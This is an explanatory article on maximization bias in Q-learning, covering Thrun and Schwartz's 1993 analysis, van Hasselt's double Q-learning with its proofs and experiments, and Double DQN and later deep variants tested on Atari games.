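# Maximization bias: why Q-learning overestimates values and how double Q-learning corrects it

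## Why does Q-learning overestimate values, and when does that do harm?

Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989, and it became one of the most widely used methods in the field. It systematically overestimates values because it values a situation at the highest of its estimates for the actions available there. Those estimates contain errors, and the highest one tends to be too high, so the errors push the learned values up even if they average zero. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first analysis of the effect and derived conditions under which it should make learning fail.

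### States, actions and values

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes an agent, the program that learns and decides, interacting with an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step the agent observes a state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. For a robot in a maze, the state might be its position, the actions its possible moves, and the reward 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, so a move that earns nothing now can still be the right one.

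Most of the theory gives later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.95 if it comes one step later and 0.9025 if it comes two steps later. When γ is close to 0, the agent mostly ignores later rewards. Raising γ towards 1 gives even distant rewards almost their full weight.

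The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew the true action values would not need to plan ahead, because it could take the action with the highest value in every state. A rule for choosing actions in states is called a policy, and this one is the greedy policy.

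The agent does not know these values and has to learn them. In its basic form, Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The algorithm then changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. For example, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, if the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1 and the highest estimate in the next state is 3, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and the estimate rises to 2.17.

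Part of that target is an estimate. Updating one estimate from another, without waiting for the final outcome, is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn from every step. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the true action values with probability 1. Overestimation is a problem before the table converges, which can take a long time, and in the many tasks that are too large for a table.

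### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each is right on average. Of the four equally likely combinations, three include at least one +1, so their maximum is +1. In the fourth, both estimates are −1, so the maximum is −1. The average maximum is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, although both actions are worth 0.

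Sutton and Barto call this maximization bias: the average amount by which the maximum of noisy estimates exceeds the maximum of the true values. With estimates that are right on average it can never be negative, and the proof takes two steps. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any given action, so its average is at least that action's average estimate, which equals the action's true value. This holds for every action, including the best one. Writing Q̂ for the estimates and Q* for the true values:

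E[max Q̂(s, a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(s, a)] = max Q*(s, a)

Van Hasselt (2013) proved in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the bias is zero if and only if every truly best action is certain to have the highest estimate. The bias is positive if a worse action has any chance of getting the highest estimate, or if two actions tied for best have any chance of getting different estimates. This result is not specific to learning, and decision analysts know a closely related effect as the optimizer's curse.

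*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls a learned action value overestimated if it exceeds the return the agent would actually get by taking that action and then following its own greedy policy. Maximization bias, which is the bias in a single maximum over estimated action values, is a cause of this overestimation. How much of the bias ends up in the learned values depends on the task.

### How large the bias is

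Thrun and Schwartz studied function approximation, which replaces the table with a fitted function such as a neural network. The function lets the agent apply what it learned in one state to similar ones, but it introduces some error almost everywhere. They modelled this error as random noise, independent for each action and uniform between −ε and ε, and asked how large the error in the target would be if all n actions in the next state were equally good.

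The answer follows from a fact about random numbers. Rescale each error so that it lies between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers falls below y only if all n of them do, which has probability yⁿ, and its average works out at n/(n + 1). For two numbers that is 2/3, for five it is 5/6. Scaling back to the range from −ε to ε gives the average of the largest error:

c = 2ε · n/(n + 1) − ε = ε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

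The update multiplies the next state's value by γ, so the target is too high by γc on average. The overestimate c grows with the number of actions. It is a third of ε with two actions, two thirds with five, and about nine tenths with twenty.

The bias is largest when all actions are equally good. If one action's true value is lowered while the best action's stays the same, the lowered action's estimates fall too, so the maximum estimate can only fall or stay the same, while the true maximum is unchanged. In the two-action example, if the second action is truly worth −1 instead of 0, its estimate is 0 or −2, and the average maximum drops from 0.5 to 0.25. At a true value of −2 or less, its estimate can no longer exceed the first action's, and the bias disappears. In the uniform model, the bias disappears once the best action leads the next by more than 2ε. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected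 a bias close to the full γc in fine-grained navigation, where many small movements lead to about equally good places, and close to zero in games, where few moves in a position are good.

With uniform errors the bias can never exceed ε, however many actions there are, but errors with longer tails have no such limit. This matters when several agents learn together, because the maximum is then taken over every combination of their actions. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations. For normally distributed errors, *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on the bias that grows with the square root of the number of agents. An upper bound does not rule out a small bias, but *ADDQ* (2025) also gives a lower bound for Q-learning in a simple one-decision task with normally distributed rewards. This lower bound rises with the variance of the rewards and the number of actions,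 and it holds for any way of exploring that tries the actions often enough.

### How bootstrapping spreads the error

Q-learning spreads an inflated value by using it in the targets of the states that lead there. Another maximum adds more error at each step back along the path. If the error stayed in one place, a single target that is slightly too high would do little damage.

Thrun and Schwartz worked out the consequences for tasks in which moves have deterministic outcomes and the only reward is 1 for entering a goal. The true value of the last step, into the goal, is 1, that of the step before it is γ, and that of the one before that is γ². A greedy agent follows these values to the goal, so they have to rise along the path. In the worst case, every update overestimates by the full γc, and each learned value before the last step is γ times the sum of c and the value one step closer to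 the goal. The step before the last then gets γ(1 + c), and if this is more than 1, the agent ranks the two steps in the wrong order. This gives their Theorem 1, that Q-learning should fail to learn an optimal policy if γ exceeds 1/(1 + c).

With five actions and ε = 0.3, c is 0.2 and the limit on γ is 1/1.2, or about 0.833. The table compares a discount factor above the limit with one below it.

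| Step | True value, γ = 0.95 | Learned value, γ = 0.95 | True value, γ = 0.8 | Learned value, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One before | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Two before | 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Three before | 0.86 | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

At γ = 0.95, the values rise with distance from the goal, towards a limit of 3.8. An agent beside the goal would value entering it at 1 and stepping back at 0.95 × (1.14 + 0.2), or about 1.27, so it would walk away. At γ = 0.8, the learned values are also too high, some by a wide margin, but they are in the right order, so the agent still reaches the goal.

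Lowering the discount factor does not solve the problem, because it makes distant values small and the differences between them even smaller. Thrun and Schwartz considered a path of L steps on which the agent has learned every value correctly except that of the first step. The gap between the first two true values is γ^(L−1) − γ^L, and the overestimation γc must not exceed it. For a path of ten steps with five actions and ε = 0.05, only discount factors between about 0.80 and 0.95 meet this condition. With 60 steps and five actions, no γ works unless ε is below 0.00943, which is less than one per cent of the reward at the goal. With 1,000 steps, the limit on ε is 0.00055.

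These figures describe a bad case because they assume the full bias wherever it matters, which requires actions of equal value. Action values can be nearly equal when γ is high. At γ = 0.95, stepping back from the goal and returning loses less than a tenth of the reward, well within an error of 0.3. The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful, as Thrun and Schwartz pointed out. An error that all actions share shifts every estimate equally and creates no maximization bias, and when a network computes several action values from the same internal features, those values will probably share some of their errors.

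### The robot experiment

Thrun and Schwartz tested the analysis on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal from arbitrary starting positions. The robot sensed the distance and direction of the goal and of an obstacle, and had five actions. The reward was 1 for entering the goal and −1 for a collision. They tried six function approximators: a memory-based method that fits local polynomials to stored examples, and five kinds of neural network whose units computed different functions. Each action had its own approximator.

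The memory-based method did best, with two of the networks close behind. A fourth approximator was mediocre for a narrow range of discount factors, and two did no better than chance. For the memory-based method, the experimenters also varied γ from 0.1 to 0.98, averaging eight runs for each curve and testing on twenty separate starting positions. Learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. In the mediocre network, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1, the largest reward. Small errors can add up to an excess of that size. At γ = 0.98, a c of 0.2 repeated at every step adds up to 9.8.

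Learning broke down at high γ, as Theorem 1 predicts, even though the task violated several of the theorem's assumptions, which supports the theory. But the experiment did not include a run with the same approximators and the bias removed. The evidence that overestimation caused the failures comes from inspecting the learned values, and networks of that period could fail for other reasons. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) isolates the noise better by adding normally distributed noise with mean zero to the action values inside the target. Q-learning, which uses the highest action value, converged faster than SARSA, which averages over the actions its policy would take, but Q-learning's estimates settled above the optimal values.

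Thrun and Schwartz closed with five possible remedies:

- approximators with unlimited memory, whose error can shrink to zero as examples accumulate;
- targets that include more of the rewards actually received and rely less on estimates;
- a fixed cost per step in place of discounting, so that neighbouring values stay the same distance apart however far away the goal is;
- an artificial cost on actions, set to offset the expected overestimation;
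- approximators that lean towards low predictions where data are sparse.

All five reduce or offset the error, but the fourth requires knowing the error's size in advance. None changes the maximization step itself, which double Q-learning split in 2010 into choosing an action and estimating its value.

### When overestimation does harm

Overestimating every value by the same amount, even a large amount, doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because the greedy policy depends only on which action has the highest value. Sutton and Barto set a version of this as an exercise: in a continuing task, adding a constant to every reward adds a constant to the value of every state. At γ = 0.95, an extra 0.1 per step raises every value by 2 but doesn't change what the agent does.

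Maximization bias usually varies from state to state, because it is larger where rewards are noisier, where there are more actions and where the actions' values are closer together. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better than others, which directly harms the policy. They also noted that estimation errors can cause overestimation whatever their source, including random rewards, a poor fit and the lack of experience that every learner starts with.

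Uneven bias can help if it happens to favour the right action. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) shows that bias can both help and harm, using a small task adapted from Sutton and Barto. From the starting state, the agent can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, to a second state with eight actions. Each of the eight ends the episode with a random reward drawn uniformly from within 1 of the same mean. If the agent tried each action once and used the rewards as its value estimates, it would overestimate the second state's value by 7/9, or about 0.78, on average, according to the 1993 lemma with n = 8 and ε = 1.

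When the mean is +0.1, going left is the right choice, and the inflated value leads the agent to make it. Q-learning found the best policy faster than any of the alternatives in this case. The same inflation does harm when the mean is −0.1, because it repeatedly leads the agent left when that is the wrong choice. Q-learning still found the best policy eventually, but methods that tend to underestimate found it sooner. The results are averages over 5,000 runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On this evidence, the harm depends on whether the noisy parts of a task are also the bad parts, which the algorithm cannot determine beforehand.

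This overestimation may resemble optimism in the face of uncertainty, an established technique in which designers inflate values on purpose so that the agent explores. One method is to start every estimate far too high. Sutton and Barto give an example with ten actions whose true values are mostly between −2 and 2 and whose estimates all start at 5. Each action the agent tries yields less than its estimate, so the estimate falls and the agent switches to another action, until it has tried them all several times. Another method is to add a bonus to each action's estimate that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. In both designs, the inflation applies to actions the agent knows little about and fades as it gains experience with them.

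Maximization bias affects estimates the agent has already updated, which van Hasselt and colleagues describe as "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". Because nothing marks an inflated value as doubtful, the agent returns to options whose estimates were lucky or badly fitted, whether or not it has anything left to learn about them. Returning does not reliably correct the error, because the next target also takes a maximum over noisy estimates. When the noise comes from a function that cannot fit the true values, more experience does not remove it.

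### Why positive errors last longer

Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, gives a reason to expect learning to reduce overestimates more slowly than underestimates, which would increase the damage. Most earlier analyses bound the size of the error without regard to its direction. Lee split the error into a positive part, where estimates are too high, and a negative part, where they are too low, and derived a separate rate of decline for each.

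The difference arises because Q-learning values a state by the maximum of its action estimates. A state's estimated value is never below the estimate for its truly best action, so that action's error limits how far the state can be underestimated. But an overestimate of any action can become the maximum. The bound on negative errors therefore has to follow only one optimal policy, while the bound on positive errors has to allow for switching among all possible policies. The guaranteed decline is never faster for positive errors than for negative ones, and it can be much slower.

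Lee illustrates the gap with one state and two actions. Both actions lead back to the same state and earn nothing, so both are truly worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.05, and the agent takes the first action nine times out of ten. Lee starts the first estimate at −20 and the second at +1, then follows the average effect of each update, so no noise is involved. The first estimate moves quickly towards 0.9 times the higher one. By his formulas, it reaches zero after about 70 updates and then keeps rising. The second estimate is the maximum, so its target is 0.9 times its own value, and it gets only a tenth of the updates. After those same 70 updates it has fallen from 1 to about 0.97, and it needs some 1,400 to halve. A single simulated run with random sampling showed the same pattern.

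Lee interprets this result cautiously. His theorems compare two upper bounds, and a bound that falls more slowly does not prove a slower decline in any particular run. The theorems also do not show that Q-learning's errors are positive on average. They assume a constant step size and independently drawn samples, whereas an agent normally visits states in sequence.

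## How does double Q-learning correct the bias?

Lan and colleagues adapted their small task, a choice between a certain 0 on the right and noisy rewards on the left, from Example 6.7 in Sutton and Barto's textbook. In the textbook version, the starting state is A and the state on the left is B. The rewards at B are normally distributed with mean −0.1 and variance 1, so going left is always the wrong choice.

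Sutton and Barto averaged 10,000 runs of Q-learning on this task. All estimates started at zero, the step size α was 0.1 and the discount factor γ was 1. The agent was ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so it took a random action a tenth of the time and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. Half of the random actions in state A go left, so even an agent with correct estimates would go left 5% of the time. Q-learning at first went left much more often than right, and in the long run it still went left about 5 percentage points more often than this 5% minimum.

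The early preference comes from having few samples of each action at B. The bias persists because the step size α stays constant at 0.1. Each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the newest reward, so the estimate keeps fluctuating. With rewards of variance 1, its long-run variance V satisfies V = (1 − α)²V + α², which gives V = α/(2 − α), or about 0.053.

The book does not specify the number of actions at B, so suppose there are ten and the agent samples them equally often. Each estimate then has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the highest of ten independent normal estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. The estimated value of B would average −0.1 + 1.54 × 0.23, or about +0.25, and the agent would keep going left. An ε-greedy agent does better because it mostly repeats the action with the highest estimate, and more samples tend to lower an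 estimate that was too high by chance.

### Choosing with one set of estimates, valuing with another

Sutton and Barto trace the problem to using the same samples both to find the action with the highest estimate and to estimate its value. The luck that makes an action rank highest also inflates its estimated value. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) calls the usual method, which simply takes the highest estimate, the single estimator. Itoffers a double estimator that separates the two steps by randomly splitting the samples into two sets and computing an average for every option from each set. The first set determines which option looks best, and the second provides the estimate of that option's value.

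Van Hasselt's doctoral thesis, *Insights in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), illustrates the difference with two dice. A throw of either die averages 3.5, but the higher of the two throws averages 4.47. The double estimator uses the first throws only to pick a die and takes its estimate from a new throw of that die, which averages 3.5 whichever die was picked.

The double estimator removes the overestimation but can err in the other direction, as van Hasselt proved in his Lemma 1. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, and let a* be the option with the highest estimate in the first set. Let Q₂ be the second set of estimates, independent of the first and each right on average. Then:

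E[Q₂(a*)] ≤ max μᵢ

The two sides are equal only if a* is certain to be one of the truly best options.

To prove this, suppose option j comes out on top in the first set. Because the second set is independent, this tells us nothing about the error in Q₂(j), which still averages μⱼ. Averaging over all the options that might come out on top gives:

E[Q₂(a*)] = Σ P(a* = j) μⱼ

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the true values, with weights that add up to 1, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It is below the largest if a worse option has any chance of getting the highest estimate in the first set. The argument fails for the single estimator, because the option with the highest estimate in the first set is probably overestimated in that set.

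Sutton and Barto call the double estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for the option chosen. This is consistent with the lemma because the first set sometimes picks a worse option, and the estimate from the second set then reflects that option's lower value. On average, the double estimate is below the best option's value by exactly the average loss from choosing wrongly.

Suppose two options are truly worth 0 and 0.5, and the averages over all the data have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The single estimator gives about 0.85 on average, which is 0.35 too high. Splitting the same data in half doubles the variance of each average, so the option with the higher average in the first half is the better one only about 60% of the time. The double estimator averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30, which is 0.20 too low. If both options were worth 0.5, the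 double estimator would be correct on average, while the single estimator would average 0.56 too high.

### How large the underestimation is

The underestimation is largest when the gap between the options is moderate. If the gap is small, choosing the worse option lowers the expected estimate only slightly, and if the gap is large, the worse option is rarely chosen. In his thesis, van Hasselt calculated the bias of both estimators for two uniform distributions of width 1 whose means differ by D, with one sample per estimate. The single estimator is too high by (1 − D)³/6, at most 0.167 when D = 0. The double estimator is too low by D(1 − D)²/2, at most 0.074 when D = 1/3.

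He also simulated each method's worst case with normally distributed estimates. The single estimator does worst when all options are equally good. The double estimator does worst when one option is best and all the others are worse by the same moderate amount. The table gives the average errors in standard deviations of one estimate.

| Number of options | Single estimator | Double estimator |
|---|---|---|
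| 2 | +0.57 | −0.24 |
| 10 | +1.55 | −0.74 |
| 100 | +2.51 | −1.32 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | −1.59 |

This comparison gives each of the double estimator's two sets as much data as the single estimator has. If the two sets had to split that amount of data, the double estimator's errors would grow by a factor of about 1.41, to −1.04 for ten options, but would still be smaller than the single estimator's.

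In some cases only the double estimator is biased. If one of the two dice always shows six, the single estimator gives the correct value, 6. The double estimator, breaking ties at random, picks the ordinary die one time in twelve, so it averages 5.79. Throwing each die twice before choosing raises the average to 5.97.

### The algorithm

Double Q-learning applies the double estimator to the maximum in Q-learning's target. It keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and repeats the following steps:

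1. In state s, choose an action a using both tables, for example ε-greedily on the average of their entries.
2. Take the action and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Flip a fair coin to decide which table to update.
4. For Q₁, find the action a* with the highest value in Q₁(s′, ·) and set Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a) ].
5. For Q₂, find the action b* with the highest value in Q₂(s′, ·) and set Q₂(s, a) ← Q₂(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q₁(s′, b*) − Q₂(s, a) ].
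6. Continue from s′.

For example, suppose the reward is 0, γ is 1, and the next state has two actions, with values 1.2 and 0.4 in Q₁ and 0.3 and 0.9 in Q₂. If the coin selects Q₁, the algorithm picks the first action, which has the highest value in Q₁, and uses its value in Q₂, 0.3, as the target. Q-learning with Q₁ alone would have used 1.2. With α = 0.1 and an old estimate of 0.5, the entry falls to 0.48 instead of rising to 0.57. If the coin selects Q₂, the algorithm picks the second action, and the target is its value in Q₁, 0.4. Both targets are low because the action with the highest value in one table has the lower value in the other. When the two tables have similar values, the target is almost the same as in Q-learning.

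The second table doubles the memory, but each step still updates only one entry. Van Hasselt argued that the method uses data as efficiently as Q-learning because the agent consults both tables when it acts. That holds for choosing actions, but the agent uses only about half of its experience to update each table, so the entries are noisier and a* is wrong more often. The tables also have to stay separate, because updating both towards the average of the two targets would make them equal and bring the overestimation back.

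Lemma 1 assumes independent estimates, so it does not apply exactly to the full algorithm. Each table's targets depend partly on the other table's values, so an error in one table can affect the other.

### Convergence

Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the true action values with probability 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a table entry for each pair, a discount factor below 1 and rewards with finite variance. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and both tables must keep receiving updates. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that learning can overcome any starting error, while the sum of their squares must stay finite, so that the noise averages out. A step size of 1/n at an entry's nth update meets both step-size conditions, but the constant 0.1 in Example 6.7 does not.

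The proof treats each update of Q₁ as an ordinary Q-learning update plus a correction, γ[Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s′, a*)]. Earlier work had shown that the ordinary update brings a table closer to the true values on average. The proof therefore only has to show that the two tables become equal, because the correction then vanishes.

Let d be the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries of the two tables. Because the coin is fair, the difference Q₂(s, a) − Q₁(s, a) moves on average towards γ[Q₁(s′, b*) − Q₂(s′, a*)]. If the bracket is positive, it is at most Q₁(s′, a*) − Q₂(s′, a*), because no action has a higher value in Q₁ than a*. This is the difference between the two tables' values for the same action, so it is at most d. If the bracket is negative, the same argument works with the tables exchanged. Each difference therefore moves on average towards a value no larger than γd in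 size, and because γ is below 1, the differences shrink to zero.

Q-learning converges under almost the same conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either algorithm. They differ in the errors they make before converging.

### Roulette and the grid world

Van Hasselt's first experiment modelled roulette as a task with one state and 171 actions. The player can bet $1 in 170 ways or walk away, which ends the game with a reward of $0. A bet returns the player to the same state, and almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. The best next action is to walk away, so the true value of a bet is about −$0.05. The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated the value estimates of all 171 actions.

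After 100,000 trials with a step size of 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a step size of 1/n^0.8, which gives recent targets more weight, the values were between $9.58 and $9.64. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster and showed no significant underestimation. These are averages over ten runs.

The values are too close together for a few lucky bets to explain the error. All bets lead back to the same state, so the same inflated maximum enters all their targets. With a step size of 1/n, each estimate is the average of all its targets so far, including the most extreme early ones. In his thesis, van Hasselt derived that the overestimation in such a loop shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(γ − 1), where N is the number of trials. At γ = 0.95, halving the overestimation takes about a million times as many trials.

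In the second experiment, the agent started in one corner of a small grid, four moves from a goal in the opposite corner. Each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, for an average of −1. Any action at the goal gave a reward of 5 and ended the episode, so the best policy averaged 0.2 per step. Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning over 10,000 steps, averaged over 10,000 runs. But its estimate of the value of the best action in the starting state was hardly closer than Q-learning's to the true value of about 0.36.

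Van Hasselt attributed double Q-learning's better policies to the direction of its errors. An agent keeps returning to an action it overestimates, but is more likely to try others if it underestimates that action. The Q-learning agents often walked into a corner and kept bumping into the wall, which left them in the same state and created a loop like the one in roulette. By the time the values there had fallen, the agents could repeat the process at other walls. In preliminary tests, higher discount factors made Q-learning perform even worse but had almost no effect on double Q-learning.

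Both experiments had very noisy rewards, which suits double Q-learning. The thesis adds a task in which Q-learning does better. One action leads to a state with two further actions, whose rewards average −1 and +1. The rewards are fixed in one version and uniformly distributed with a width of 6 in the other. In the second version, the gap between the averages is a third of the width, which is the worst case for the double estimator. Q-learning estimated the first action's value more accurately in both versions. But Van Hasselt found no task where Q-learning's advantage was as striking as double Q-learning's in roulette and the grid world.

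*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) proposes adjusting the bias in tasks with many actions by shortlisting the K actions with the highest values in one table. With K = 1, the method is identical to double Q-learning, which has a negative bias. Increasing K can move the bias through zero to positive values.

### What remains in Example 6.7

In Example 6.7, Sutton and Barto found double Q-learning essentially unaffected by maximization bias. The task is favourable because all the actions at state B have the same mean reward. Whichever action has the highest value in one table is therefore a best action, so the estimate is not lowered by selecting a worse one.

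Lee, Yang and Park (2026), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, repeated the experiment and found that double Q-learning still went left slightly more than 5% of the time after learning had levelled off. They call this a positive bias, but maximization may not be the cause. With a constant step size, the estimate for going left keeps fluctuating around −0.1, and the agent prefers left whenever the estimate rises above 0. This fluctuation could also explain part of Q-learning's long-run excess over 5%. Their own method, which needs only one table, reached 5% faster, although they had carefully tuned its settings for this task.

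### Who found the bias and the remedy

Van Hasselt wrote in 2010 that earlier work had overlooked how the maximum in Q-learning causes overestimation. He cited research on the same bias in economics, decision analysis and auctions, but not Thrun and Schwartz's 1993 analysis of it in Q-learning. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver cited that analysis in 2016. Sutton and Barto credit van Hasselt with introducing both maximization bias and double learning, but crediting him with introducing the bias leaves out Thrun and Schwartz's work.

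Van Hasselt has a stronger claim to double learning, though his thesis names a forerunner. In 2007, Mannor and colleagues proposed splitting an agent's experience into a calibration set and a validation set when it estimates values from a learned model of its environment. They claimed this removed the bias, but van Hasselt used his lemma to show that it can leave a negative bias.

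## Does the correction work with deep neural networks?

Van Hasselt's convergence proof applies when values are stored in a table, but a table doesn't work for playing a video game from the screen, because the agent hardly ever sees the same picture twice. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a deep neural network and called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN. It reached human-level scores on many of the 49 Atari 2600 games they tried. A year later, van Hasselt and colleagues examined whether DQN overestimates values and whether that makes it play worse.

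### How DQN works

The network takes in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one action value for each action. It has about 1.5 million adjustable weights, written θ. As before, the algorithm computes a Q-learning target for an observed step. It then shifts all the weights slightly to move the network's output closer to the target, since there is no single table entry to change. This also changes the values of other states, sometimes for the worse.

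DQN has two further parts that make learning much more stable. The replay memory stores the last million steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state. After every four steps of play, the algorithm draws 32 stored steps at random and trains on them. The target network is an older copy of the network, with weights θ⁻, that supplies the values used in the targets. Every 10,000 steps, the algorithm copies the current weights into it. Between these updates, the targets stay fixed while the current network learns to match them.

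Neither part changes the maximization step. Still, there were reasons to expect little overestimation. Atari games are deterministic, so their rewards have little of the randomness that made Q-learning overestimate values at roulette, and a deep network is flexible enough to fit complicated value functions closely.

### Errors from any source

Thrun and Schwartz had traced overestimation to functions that fit the true values poorly, and van Hasselt had traced it to random rewards. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper needs neither. Take a state in which all m actions have the same true value V*, with m at least 2. Suppose the errors in the estimates sum to zero and the average of their squares is C, which is above zero. Then:

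max Q(s, a) ≥ V* + √(C/(m − 1))

With five actions and C = 1, the highest estimate is at least 0.5 too high. It is exactly 0.5 too high when four estimates are 0.5 above the true value and the fifth is 2 below it.

Let b = √(C/(m − 1)) and suppose, for contradiction, that every error is below b. The errors sum to zero and are not all zero, so at least one is negative. Let n be the number of errors that are not negative, so n is at most m − 1. These n errors sum to less than nb, and their squares sum to less than nb². The negative errors cancel them, so their absolute values also sum to less than nb, and their squares sum to less than n²b². All the squares together therefore sum to less than n(n + 1)b², which is at most m(m − 1)b² = mC. But the squares average C, so they sum to exactly mC. This contradiction shows that at least one error is b or more.

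The 1993 analysis gave an average over random, independent errors. This theorem holds for any single set of errors that meets its conditions, including errors that depend on one another, as a network's probably do. The bound is the smallest bias that such errors can produce, and it shrinks as the number of actions grows, even though the typical bias increases. For double Q-learning, the lower bound on the size of the error is zero, which means only that the double estimate can be exactly right.

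Van Hasselt and colleagues showed by fitting curves that limited data is enough to cause the bias, even without noise. They gave each of ten actions the same true value, which varied smoothly with the state, and fitted a separate polynomial to each action's exact values at a handful of states. Each action's data had a gap in a different place. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials matched the data points better but strayed further from the true value between them, which made the overestimation worse.

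### Double DQN

Double Q-learning needs a second set of estimates, and DQN already has one in its target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore let the current network choose the action and the target network value it. They called this Double DQN. The two targets are:

| Algorithm | Target |
|---|---|
| DQN | r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* has the highest value under θ⁻ |
| Double DQN | r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* has the highest value under θ |

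Suppose the target network's values for two actions are 1.0 and 1.4, and the current network's values are 1.2 and 0.9. DQN uses the target network's higher value, 1.4. Double DQN picks the first action, which has the higher value in the current network, and uses the target network's value for it, 1.0. Double DQN leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged and needs no extra network.

Double DQN's two sets of estimates are only partly independent, because the target network is an earlier state of the current network, trained on much of the same experience. If one network overvalues an action, the other probably does too. Immediately after a refresh, the two networks are identical, so the same action has the highest value in both and Double DQN's target is the ordinary Q-learning target. The correction returns only as further training moves the current network away from its copy. For this reason,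 van Hasselt and colleagues lengthened the interval between refreshes from 10,000 to 30,000 steps in a tuned version of Double DQN.

### The Atari results

To measure overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the values a network predicted during play with the discounted rewards its best policy actually collected. DQN's values were too high in all 49 games, by widely varying amounts. In Pong the excess was slight and DQN still played perfectly. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates grew so large that the graphs need a logarithmic scale, and scores fell as the estimates rose sharply.

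Q-learning with a neural network can also become unstable for reasons unrelated to the maximum, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Double DQN provides better evidence because it changed only the target and learned both games much more steadily. The 1993 robot experiment didn't include such a comparison.

In the scores below, 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. In the standard test, the agent played for up to five minutes from near the normal start of the game. An agent could do well there by memorizing a sequence of moves, so in a second test it played for up to 30 minutes from each of 100 positions taken from a human expert's games.

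| Score over 49 games | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Median, standard start | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Mean, standard start | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Median, human starts | 47.5% | 88.4% |
| Mean, human starts | 122.0% | 273.1% |

Double DQN used settings that Mnih and colleagues had tuned for DQN, so the comparison, if anything, favours DQN. The version tuned for Double DQN reached a median of 116.7% with human starts, but it also explored less and had a slightly different output layer, so not all of that gain comes from reducing the bias.

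Despite its higher medians, Double DQN scored lower than DQN in 18 games in the standard test. It scored higher in 30, and neither algorithm scored any points in Montezuma's Revenge. Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, while Centipede fell from 63% to 21% and Venture from 32% to 8%. With human starts, scores fell in only eight games, and most of these were different ones. Centipede rose from 22% to 39%, while Wizard of Wor, which had improved in the standard test, fell from slightly below random play to slightly further below it. Results for single games depend heavily on the test, so the main evidence for Double DQN is the overall improvement, which appears in both tests.

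### Two value functions that update from each other

Double DQN left open how much better a fuller version of double Q-learning would do. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, first released in July 2025 and revised in November 2026, Nagarajan, White and Machado trained two value functions, each with its own target network. To update the first function, its target network chooses the action and the second function's target network estimates that action's value. The target networks swap roles to update the second function. The two functions train on separate random samples from the same replay memory.

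The researchers built three versions of double Q-learning with deep networks. In the two-headed version, the two value functions share every layer except the last. The second version shares fewer layers, and the third uses two separate networks. The researchers ran each version and Double DQN five times on each of 57 Atari games. To make memorized sequences less useful, they had the simulator repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose.

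Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it never scored, so reusing the target network did not fully correct the bias. The two-headed version overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and learned better in 47. Its average score over the middle half of all runs was 31% higher than Double DQN's, and the partly shared version's was 32% higher.

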